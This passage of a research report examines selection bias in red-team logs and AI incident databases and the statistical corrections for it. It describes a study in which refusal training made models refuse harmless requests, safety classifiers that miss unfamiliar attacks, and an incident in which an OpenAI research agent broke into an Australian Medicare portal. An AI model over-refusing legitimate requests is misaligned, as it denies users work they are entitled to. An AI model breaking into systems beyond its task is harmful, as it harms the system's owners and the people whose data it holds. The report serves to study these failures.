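With a harm rate of 1%, we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding none shifts the odds about 14-fold towards a rate of 0.5%. A test this small would almost always find no failures if the rate were 0.01% or 0.005%, so a clean result barely helps to distinguish them. Shifting the odds tenfold towards the lower rate would take 458 clean prompts for the first pair of rates and 46,049 for the second. Rare failures can still matter, because a system that fails in 0.01% of a million daily conversations fails 100 times a day.

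The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain many variations on the same request. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of variations and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The 14-fold shift at a harm rate of 1% then shrinks to about twofold. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but it is clear that correlation between prompts makes the shift smaller.

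Testers who adapt to the system's responses can learn more from fewer attempts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. But if the campaign succeeds 85% of the time against an acceptable model, its failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't make a campaign a good test of safety.

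To use this reasoning, a developer needs to try the campaign on a model known to have the flaw. Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes the result of such a check. The developer also needs to count the whole campaign as one trial, because prompts that each depend on the last response are not independent tests.

A clean result also provides no evidence about ordinary use unless the test prompts resemble what users write. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The test prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

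### One failure is enough to prove possibility

Red-teamers can reply that a log is meant to find failures, not to serve as a survey. A single reproducible failure proves that the system can fail in that way, however the testers chose their prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and say that their criticism doesn't apply to red teaming used as an "existence proof". Similarly, one court judgment for an injured cyclist proves that such a claim can win, even if most similar claims settled.

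The reply is right that a failure proves the system can cause harm, but that doesn't make the failure rate a reliable estimate of how often it does. Suppose a test of 520 independent prompts produces exactly one failure. That result is nearly seven times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it is evidence for the lower rate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had little time or access. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that developers often change a system after testing, so an old log may describe flaws that no longer exist and understate newer ones.

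### What models learn from attacks

There is little direct evidence about how gaps in a red-team log affect models trained on it. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here trained a model on a developer's complete log and then tested it in the areas that the testers ignored. The studies do show that models trained on attacks can refuse harmless requests, and that safety classifiers can miss unfamiliar attacks.

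The evidence on harmless requests is stronger. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful requests paired with refusals. They also made a harmless version of each request by removing the harmful part. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally.

Before training, one model refused 3.6% of the harmless counterparts to a set of harmful requests. After training on the harmful requests alone, it refused every harmless counterpart. Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced this only to 71%. Neither training set included acceptable requests about the same subjects as the harmful ones, so the model had no examples showing, for instance, that theft, rather than a filing cabinet, made a request harmful.

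Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training examples. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with about 22,000 general examples, but only 1% when trained with 248 examples based on the harmless twins. However, the share of harmful requests that got past the model rose from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8% on three tests. The model also refused 59% of the requests on a test made up of harmless requests that look harmful. These were fairly small models, and the one in this example had been modified to remove its refusals, so the figures may not apply to commercial chatbots.

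*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained against automatically generated attacks. The model resisted several kinds of attack but refused too many harmless requests that were framed like the attacks.

The evidence on missed failures is harder to interpret. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall score classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The mix of prompts may explain part of the drop, because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, and a lenient classifier does well on harmless prompts. But the totals imply a large drop even among harmful prompts, from at least 85% caught in the public set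 to at most 36% in the new one.

The classifiers may have seen some of the public prompts in training, as Young suggests, or the new prompts may have been harder. Another classifier's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points, so a large drop isn't inevitable. Results can also vary by type of attack. At its normal setting, the classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) caught every example of two types that differed from its training data and none of a third. A more sensitive setting caught all three types, but such settings can also block more harmless requests.

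Developers can use red teaming to fill gaps in their data, but only gaps they have already noticed. *StepSafe* (2026) describes training data for a system that monitors AI agents as they carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers added 512 unsafe examples, concentrating on failures that were rare in earlier records, and paired each with a harmless twin. This more than tripled the share of unsafe examples in which an agent responded badly to an incident.

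## Which AI failures reach an incident database?

Incident databases, unlike red-team logs, collect harms and near-harms from ordinary use, but a case usually gets in only if a news outlet has written about it. The databases therefore contain a small and unusual fraction of all AI failures.

### How the databases find cases

Two of the best-known collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one works.

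The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people who send in links, mostly to news articles. Editors decide whether each link describes an incident, which the AIID defines as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles about failures they happen to read about, rather than searching for cases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the heaviest submitters were current or former AIID editors, so the reading habits of a few people affect what the database contains.

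AIM instead takes groups of articles about the same event from a news service and uses language models to sort the events into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The OECD listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards in late November 2026. Some are minor. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) describes a four-hour fault that caused no reported harm beyond inconvenience.

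AIM also counts some events more than once. It groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so if a victim's family sues months after a death, AIM may count the lawsuit as a second incident. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, screened AIM's records for actual harm and merged the duplicates. They ended up with 6,129 incidents from AIM and 2,872 from the AIID and a third collection, the AIAAIC repository.

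The choice of database can determine how much evidence a researcher has. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children. AIM supplied 1,143 of them and the AIID only 47.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. A case can drop out at any of them, as it can at any stage of a legal dispute. The table gives invented probabilities for two kinds of harm. Each probability applies only to cases that passed the earlier filters.

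| Filter | Driverless car injures a pedestrian | Credit model unfairly rejects an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 100% | 20% |
| They attribute it to AI | 95% | 25% |
| Somebody makes a record that survives | 95% | 50% |
| The record reaches a person who reports it | 90% | 10% |
| The database picks up the report | 80% | 40% |
| The case fits the database's definition | 95% | 50% |
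| **Chance of an entry** | **62%** | **0.05%** |

A crash is at most nine times as likely as an unfair rejection to pass any single filter, but more than 1,200 times as likely to pass all of them. Ten crashes would produce about six database entries, while 10,000 unfair rejections would produce about five.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, sudden, dramatic and novel harms that obviously involve AI are more likely to reach an incident database, especially when the victims speak English and have the means to make themselves heard. Slow or widely spread harms are seldom recorded, particularly if they affect marginalised people or if somebody has a reason to keep quiet.

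Investment scams give a rough idea of how many cases never reach the database. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, while the AIID had 21 entries about Americans losing money to scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one entry can cover many victims. The FBI's count also misses most victims. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of people who lose money to mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

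Companies rarely disclose their own AI incidents to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The companies were also selective in their general warnings to investors. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes.

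### Why the count can rise while systems get safer

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a count of incidents mixes three quantities. As an equation:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × probability that a harm is recorded

Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred, such as the number of conversations with a chatbot or miles driven by a car. In this invented example, the count doubles from 10 to 20 for three different reasons.

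| | Conversations | Harms per million | Total harms | Chance of being recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Second year, more use of a safer system | 40 million | 10 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Second year, more press attention | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, a more dangerous system | 10 million | 40 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

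An AI incident database has no entries for conversations that went well, just as a red-team log that includes only successful attacks has no entries for attacks that failed. A model trained only on the database could not learn what distinguishes failures from conversations that went well.

Driverless cars are an exception, because US companies must report certain crashes and publish some figures on the miles their cars drive. Mengesha and colleagues report that recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles to about 5.4. The 2025 distance is partly extrapolated, but the crash rate would have risen only if the true distance was below about 108 million miles.

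### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also applied their method to a harm with much poorer data. They wanted to know how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in conversations where Americans sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and estimated how many harms each described. It found two entries in 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harms rose much more, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

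Two of the 2025 entries account for nearly all of that increase. One is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal ideation, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Mengesha and colleagues don't report how much of the increase came from each. Of the other ten entries, six describe individual cases, three describe safety tests, and one a warning from the American Psychological Association.

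A company's decision to publish a statistic can therefore look like a surge in harm. The OpenAI figure also counts people whom a bad response could have harmed, including those who got a good one, so in the equation it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm.

AIM's results had a similar problem. Matching entries rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

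The researchers then made a separate estimate that didn't depend on incident reports:

- They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, based on figures for ChatGPT's users and its share of web traffic.
- OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
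- OpenAI had also published test results for its models. From these, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% of the time in August and September, and 8% of the time after that.

The result was about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Bad responses grew by a factor of 1.7 while conversations tripled, so the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to about 33%.

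Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "Mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per unit of exposure is falling. Their program gave that label a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating", where both are rising. The program moves weight to "Unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt, so the 58.6% understates how strongly the inputs support a fall in harm per conversation. Without that adjustment, the same inputs imply about an 82% chance of a fall.

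The inputs are a bigger concern. The harm and exposure figures both use the same estimate of conversations, so it cancels when one figure is divided by the other. The whole improvement therefore comes from OpenAI's test results for its own models, which the researchers applied to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. OpenAI also ran these tests on challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones.

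### A breach that took three months to become public

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the government agency responsible for the portal, whose staff read the message the next day.

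On 24 September, 97 days after the breach, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's announcement. The case might never have entered a database if OpenAI hadn't reviewed its old runs or had kept the result to itself.

The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach under 18 June, the US date when it happened. The entry was not yet in the database in early September, but by December it appeared among the June incidents. Recent months therefore tend to look safer than they were until the late reports arrive, and a forecasting model may treat this as a real decline. Mengesha and colleagues' search program sensibly leaves out the most recent three months by default, though the breach took slightly longer than that to become public.

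Other entries may instead be dated later than the harm. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 865 had no reported start date, so the researchers had to use the date under which the database listed them.

### What a model would over- and under-predict

A model trained on incident reports can learn which kinds of failure are common in the database, but this can be misleading. Suppose there are 1,000 deepfake impersonations and 1,000 serious mistakes by employees who secretly used a chatbot. If 5% of the impersonations and 0.1% of the mistakes enter the database, it will contain 50 impersonations and one mistake. The model will predict that 98% of these failures are impersonations, when only half are.

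In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC databases. They warn that sensational topics such as deepfakes may be overreported, while people have reason to hide unauthorised use of AI at work or in school. Companies also have little incentive to publicise problems they find while building a system. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, but a failure of safety guardrails contributed to only 13. A model trained on these cases would predict that guardrail failures are rare, even though they may only appear rare because outsiders can't easily see them.

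Harms that build up gradually are also likely to be missing, because both databases define an incident as a single event. Li and colleagues give the loss of critical thinking skills as an example. A model trained on incidents from these databases would have little basis for predicting that loss, however much text it had.

News reports also rarely explain why a system failed. Richards and colleagues cite several earlier critics who concluded that these reports usually lack the detail developers need to avoid repeating a mistake. The AIID has tried to get more information from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had an official response. A model that predicts the technical cause of a failure would therefore often be trained on guesses about that cause.

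This matters for a main finding of Jiao and colleagues, that harms to children occur more often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment than alongside defects in the model. A journalist can easily see that a school sent armed police after a false alarm, but usually can't see what was wrong with the detection software. The finding may well be true even so. Jiao and colleagues list missing technical detail and uneven geographic coverage among the limitations of incident data, and they treat their findings about what causes failures as provisional.

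### A forecast based on incident counts

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage, although forecasting is an established practice in other safety-critical fields. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) based a forecast on AIM's monthly counts of incidents and hazards from January 2018 to October 2024. The counts rose from about 20 a month in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024.

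They extended the series with exponential smoothing, which projects past values forward and gives the most recent ones the most weight. In their worst case, the count could pass 2,500 a month by 2030. In the average case it reaches about 1,000, and in the best case it falls below its level at the time of the forecast.

The forecast has no separate terms for exposure or the chance that an incident is recorded. It could help a regulator decide how many staff it needs to read reports, but it can't show whether AI systems will become more dangerous. Cebrian and colleagues link the scenarios to weaker or stronger regulation, but the monthly counts alone can't establish that link. In a separate simulation, they found that a regulator's choice of which reports to handle first can encourage some kinds of report and discourage others. Regulators who acted on the forecast could therefore change the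 count even if the number of harms stayed the same.

### Are trends more reliable than totals?

Mengesha and colleagues accept that the databases are incomplete but argue that they are still useful, because the entries set a minimum for the number of harms once researchers remove duplicates and check the claims. In the self-harm study, however, the individual cases in AIM gave a minimum of four harms in 2025, compared with an estimate of 4 million, so the minimum barely narrowed the range.

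Their other argument is that trends are more robust than totals. If the databases record 1% of harms in both years, the missing 99% doesn't affect the ratio between the two counts:

second count / first count = growth in exposure × growth in harms per unit of exposure

This works only if the chance of being recorded stays the same, and even then a researcher needs separate data on exposure to find the change in risk.

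We can roughly check whether the reporting bias was stable by comparing the database with an outside source. AIID entries for the deepfake investment scams rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, a factor of 1.6. Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose by a factor of 1.5. We would expect similar growth if the bias was stable, but 13 and 21 are small numbers, and the FBI's total includes frauds that didn't involve AI.

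In the self-harm study, by contrast, estimated bad responses rose by a factor of 1.7, while matching entries rose sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in AIM. Entries per estimated bad response therefore rose about 3.6-fold in the AIID and 5.8-fold in AIM. Some of this may reflect a real increase in the most serious cases, since the estimate counts every bad response, while most of the matching AIM entries concern physical self-harm, the lawsuits that followed or general patterns. But duplicates, press coverage and lawsuits also inflated the increase, so the raw counts would have badly misled anyone who assumed the bias was stable.

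Reporting bias can also work in the other direction. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined AIID incidents, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic into one index. That index grew 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

Trout and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI systems are becoming more reliable. But the same fall would appear if harm per use hadn't changed and the chance of a harm being recorded had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level. They suspect that underreporting in the AIID is growing, because journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. They also recalculated the ratio leaving out one or two of the data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. One odd series therefore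 probably didn't produce the result, but a decline in reporting that affects several series could have.

The OECD notes that AI incidents have received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by the amount of AI news partly adjusts for press interest, but a wave of stories about new products would lower the share even if the number of harms stayed the same.

Company records don't depend on journalists, but they are also biased, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation reports and actions grew 5.1-fold while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so reports and actions per message fell by only about 12%. AIID incidents per dollar that businesses spent on access to AI models fell by 91% from 2023 to 2025. The periods and measures differ, but both ratios fell, so there may have been an improvement,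 though its size is very uncertain.

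## Which statistical corrections work, and on what assumptions?

Every correction for selection needs something beyond the record of decided disputes, such as details of the missing cases, some randomness in how cases were selected, or an assumption that can't be tested from the record alone. The first methods below work only if recorded features explain the selection. Later ones allow for unrecorded reasons, and the last can work without any assumption about why cases are missing.

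### Weighting the recorded cases

Suppose 1,000 people bring injury claims against one insurer. The insurer settles most of the small claims to save legal costs, so few of them reach a ruling.

| | Claims | Rulings | Plaintiff wins | Weight | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | 60 | 42 | 10 | 420 |
| Large | 400 | 200 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 260 | 122 | | 580 |

Plaintiffs won 47% of the rulings. One in ten small claims and one in two large claims reached a ruling, so each small-claim ruling should count ten times and each large-claim ruling twice. The weighted win rate is 58%.

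This method is called inverse propensity weighting. The propensity π(x) is the probability that a case with features x enters the record, and the estimate is:

win rate = (1/n) Σ SᵢYᵢ / π(Xᵢ)

Here n is the total number of cases, including the settled ones. To train a model, a developer multiplies the penalty for each recorded case by the same weight, 1/π. Estimating π requires the features of the settled cases but not their outcomes. Court dockets can supply some of those features, but a collection of published opinions can't.

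Weighting gives the right answer if selection is ignorable and there is overlap, meaning that no kind of case is missing entirely. In their paper on algorithmic frontiers, Liu and colleagues note that a lottery would make selection ignorable, for example if a lender approved each applicant with a probability that depended only on recorded features. They warn that selection may not be ignorable when decision makers use "soft information", such as interviews or documents that never enter the data.

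The insurer's dashboard-camera footage is information of this kind. In that example, all 1,000 claims had the same features and 40% reached a ruling, so every ruling gets a weight of 2.5. The 100 recorded wins become 250, and the estimate stays at 25%, although the true figure is 60%.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, found the same weakness in a simulation. They took 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes and simulated ten loan officers, whose decisions depended partly on a hidden factor related to repayment. They hid the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. Models trained with propensity weights were about as accurate as models trained with no correction.

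Very small propensities make weighted estimates unreliable even when selection is ignorable. If only 6 of the 600 small claims had reached a ruling, each would get a weight of 100, and one different verdict would move the overall win rate by ten percentage points. If none had, weighting could not account for the small claims at all.

Search engines often face selection bias because users click on high-ranked results partly because they are more likely to see them. Developers correct for this by giving more weight to clicks on lower-ranked results. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) describes a common formula in which the chance of seeing a result is (1/rank)^η. If η is 1, a click on the tenth result counts ten times as much as a click on the first. But if the engine shows only ten results, the eleventh has no clicks to reweight,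 however relevant it is.

### Adding an outcome model

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model m(x) that predicts the chance of a plaintiff win from a case's features:

win rate = (1/n) Σ [m(Xᵢ) + Sᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / π(Xᵢ)]

The method predicts an outcome for every case, settled or decided, then uses the weighted errors on the decided cases to correct the total. The table applies the formula to the insurer's 1,000 claims, where plaintiffs would win 70% of small claims and 40% of large ones.

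| | Correct propensities (10% and 50%) | Wrong propensities (26% for every claim) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions (70% and 40%) | 58% | 58% |
| Wrong predictions (50% for every claim) | 58% | 47% |

The estimate is right if either model is right. When both are wrong, it can be as bad as no correction, as it is here.

Doubly robust estimation does not protect against hidden information, which makes both models fail because the outcome model also learns from the decided cases. In the dashboard-camera example, the outcome model would predict a 25% chance of winning and the weighted errors would average zero, so the estimate would again be 25%.

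Liu and colleagues use this kind of estimator with flexible machine-learning models. They split the data into parts so that each case's predictions come from models trained on other cases. Their confidence intervals also require the errors in both models to shrink quickly enough as the data grow.

When there are no recorded outcomes for a kind of case, the estimate depends entirely on the outcome model's extrapolation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling these gaps with the experts' judgment. As Chen and colleagues describe the method, it assumes a negative outcome when several decision makers consistently reject the same kind of case. This assumption is reasonable only if the experts are usually right. The method would be harder to apply to settlements, because an insurer that always settles a kind of claim may expect to lose at trial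 or may find trials too expensive.

### Heckman's two equations

In 1979, James Heckman published a correction that allows for hidden reasons. A standard use is to estimate how education affects wages when the data include only people who have jobs. Applied to court awards, the two equations are:

S = 1 if Wγ + u > 0

Y = Xβ + ε, recorded only if S = 1

Y is now an amount of money. W contains the features that affect whether a claim reaches judgment, X contains those that affect the award, and γ and β are their coefficients. u and ε stand for everything missing from the data. Heckman's method usually assumes they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ and standard deviations of 1 for u and σ for ε. If insurers settle claims with damaging footage, ρ is negative, because the footage raises the likely award and lowers the chance of a judgment.

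Under these assumptions:

average recorded award = Xβ + ρσλ(Wγ), where λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z)

φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. Suppose 40% of some kind of claim reach judgment, so λ is 0.97. If ρ is −0.5 and σ is $20,000, the recorded awards will average about $9,700 less than the awards would if every claim reached judgment. If 90% reached judgment, λ would be only 0.19 and the shortfall would be about $1,900.

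Researchers don't know ρ or σ in advance. They usually fit the selection equation to all cases, calculate λ for each decided case, and add λ as an input when fitting the awards. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

This procedure becomes fragile if W and X contain the same features. As z rises from −1 to 0, λ falls almost in a straight line from 1.53 to 0.80. At the midpoint it is 1.14, compared with 1.16 on an exact straight line. A researcher estimating the awards equation can then hardly separate the effect of selection from the ordinary effects of the features, except by relying on the exact shape of the bell curve. In practice, the researcher needs a variable that affects whether a case reaches judgment but has no direct effect on the award.

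Court congestion is a doubtful choice for a variable that affects whether a case settles but not how it is decided. A long wait for trial may change the parties' willingness to settle, and it has no obvious bearing on who was at fault in an accident, but a judge's caseload can affect the decision itself. In 2012, Israel appointed six senior registrars in two of its six magistrates' court districts, for reasons unrelated to how well the judges there were performing. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) finds that the appointments substantially reduced the civil caseload per judge and significantly changed both the process and the outcomes of judges' decisions.

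Congestion is therefore a doubtful choice. It may partly affect outcomes by changing which cases reach judgment, which Heckman's method allows. But judges with more time may also decide the same case differently, which would violate the method's assumptions.

Ovaisi and colleagues adapted Heckman's method to search results. They had better data for this, because a search engine can record the features of results it didn't show. The first step predicts whether the engine showed a result, and the second predicts whether a user would click on it. Their corrections were more accurate than existing ones, particularly when a result's position had at most a moderate effect on clicks.

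### Working from appellate opinions alone

A researcher with only appellate opinions can't fit Heckman's selection equation, because the settled cases are missing entirely. The online textbook chapter *Endogenous Sample Selection* uses "truncation" for data from only part of a population, such as a survey limited to people with high incomes. Hylton and Kim treat appellate awards as truncated, with an unobserved cutoff that varies from case to case.

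The cutoff comes from a rearrangement of Priest and Klein's condition for a trial. If bargaining is free, the parties continue to an appellate decision only if the damages are larger than:

threshold = (Cp + Cd) / (Pp − Pd)

Cp and Cd are now the costs of an appeal, and Pp and Pd are the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning it. If an appeal costs them $600 in total and their estimates are 20 percentage points apart, the threshold is $3,000, and they settle any smaller claim.

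Hylton and Kim write one equation for the award and another for the threshold, each with its own features and a normally distributed error. They then look for the coefficients that make the recorded awards most probable, given that each award had to exceed its threshold:

density of a recorded award v = f(v) × P(threshold < v | award = v) / P(threshold < award)

Here f(v) is the density that award v would have if no cases were missing.

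Hylton and Kim tested the method on 136 wrongful-death and related decisions by Louisiana appellate courts between 1901 and 1950. The average award was $6,872. The opinions don't include what the parties spent, so Hylton and Kim used the number of lawyers and the length of the opinion as proxies. For signs that the two sides disagreed about their chances, they looked at whether the defendant was liable for someone else's fault or its own, whether the defence blamed the person who died, and whether the plaintiff had won at trial.

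The table shows how much each feature added to the award in their simplest version, which also controlled for sex and occupation.

| | No correction | With the threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| The person who died was white, not Black | $4,006 | $6,152 |
| The plaintiffs were a widow and her children | $4,093 | $4,545 |
| Each extra dollar of monthly wages | $10.73 | $10.34 |

The effect of race grew by 54%, while the effect of wages hardly changed. In the model, settlement removes the smallest awards. If courts awarded less for the deaths of Black people, more of those claims would fall below the threshold and settle, and the awards left on record would be unusually large. The recorded awards would then understate the racial gap.

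The corrected race effect was $6,151 after Hylton and Kim added the region of the state, and $5,776 after they also added the victim's age and the number of plaintiffs. But with so few cases, the 95% margin of error on the $6,152 estimate is about $2,300, slightly more than the correction.

They warn that the threshold coefficients are unreliable and don't report them. The method therefore can't show what makes cases settle, but in simulations published in 1983 it could correct the coefficients in the main equation even when the threshold coefficients were wrong. The search for the best coefficients can also stop at an inferior solution, so they suggest repeating it from several starting points.

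The proxies are also questionable. A large award may need a longer explanation, so the opinion's length may partly depend on the award. Some awards in the data were zero, although the formula always gives a positive threshold. The statistical model can allow for these zeros only because its normally distributed threshold can be negative.

The largest assumption is that cases reach appeal because both sides are optimistic. If defendants instead settle the claims they know are strong, the missing cases may be the most valuable ones, and this correction could move the estimates in the wrong direction. Hylton and Kim call their application largely a proof of concept. Without data on the settled cases, nobody can check whether $6,152 is closer to the truth than $4,006.

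### Judges and examiners of differing leniency

Some institutions assign cases more or less at random to officials who differ in leniency. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains how researchers use this to estimate the effect of a decision, such as a patent's effect on a startup's later inventions. Comparing firms that got a patent with firms that didn't would be misleading, because stronger firms submit better applications.

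Suppose a lenient examiner grants 70% of applications and a strict one grants 50%. Firms assigned to the lenient examiner later file an average of 2.6 more applications, and the others file 2.2. If a coin flip decided the assignment, the two groups of firms should be alike in other ways. The extra 20 percentage points of patents therefore led to 0.4 more applications per firm, or two for each patent. With any number of examiners, the formula is:

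effect = Cov(outcome, leniency) / Cov(decision, leniency)

Examiner assignment must affect the outcome only through the decision, so the design would fail if lenient examiners also gave firms useful advice. It must also be close to random. The US patent office first sorts applications by technology, so researchers compare examiners only within the same specialist group and period.

Having many examiners creates a problem when each handles few applications. If an examiner handled only ten, granting one of them raises that examiner's measured leniency by ten percentage points. A strong firm then makes its own examiner look lenient, which brings back some of the bias the design was meant to remove. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a method that leaves out each firm's own application when measuring its examiner's leniency. When they reanalysed a study of startups this way, they confirmed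 that patents led to more later applications, approvals and citations, but the size and precision of the estimates changed.

#### Estimating the missing outcomes

Researchers can also use differences in judges' leniency to learn about unobserved outcomes. For example, a court might randomly assign 1,000 defendants to each of two bail judges.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 800 |
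| Released and missed court | 60 | 140 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 400 | 200 |
| Possible share who would miss court if all were released | 6% to 46% | 14% to 34% |

The two groups should be alike, so the true share must lie in both ranges, between 14% and 34%. In general, the combined range runs from the highest of the judges' lower limits to the lowest of their upper limits.

Chen and colleagues also give a formula for an exact answer. If Z is the assigned judge and S is 1 for defendants who were released:

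P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(SY, Z | X) / Cov(S, Z | X)

Here the calculation gives (0.14 − 0.06)/(0.80 − 0.60), or 40%, which is impossible because the share can't exceed 34%. The 40% is the rate among the extra people the lenient judge released, who were riskier than average in this example.

To make the formula correct for everyone, Chen and colleagues need the strong assumption that, roughly, the hidden factors affecting how much the judges differ are unrelated to whether the defendant would miss court. In this example, the lenient judge would have to release 20 percentage points more than the other judge, both among people who would miss court and among those who wouldn't. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption implausible in many real settings. In their loan simulation, a model trained to do well across the whole range of possible outcomes beat one trained with the exact formula, even when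 the assumption was true. They suggest that the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate.

#### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* compares algorithms with judges using a method called contraction. The researcher starts with the 800 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known. The algorithm picks the 200 it considers riskiest, and the researcher counts them as detained, which leaves 600 released, the same number as for the strict judge. If those 200 include 100 of the 140 people who missed court, the remaining 600 include 40. Of the 600 people the strict judge released, 60 missed court, so the algorithm made better choices at that release rate.

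The comparison uses only known outcomes, so it works even if the judges relied on information that the algorithm lacks. But it can't evaluate a policy that would release more than 80% of defendants, because even the lenient judge detained the other 20%. It is also less informative if the algorithm would have released many of the people that judge detained. The researchers tried the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

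#### Settlement is different

The parties to a lawsuit decide whether it settles, and they are not randomly assigned. Their decision depends on their lawyers, evidence and finances, all of which can be related to the strength of the claim. A court may assign judges at random, but a judge usually has much less control over settlement than over bail.

Judges have some influence on whether cases settle. Berlemann and Christmann (2019), in *Determinants of in-court settlements*, studied 860 case records from a German trial court and found that the judge's characteristics affected the chance of an in-court settlement. Rao, Sohail and colleagues (2026) studied new commercial courts in India that assign cases to judges at random, and found that cases assigned to a "settlement-prone" judge were more likely to end in mediation.

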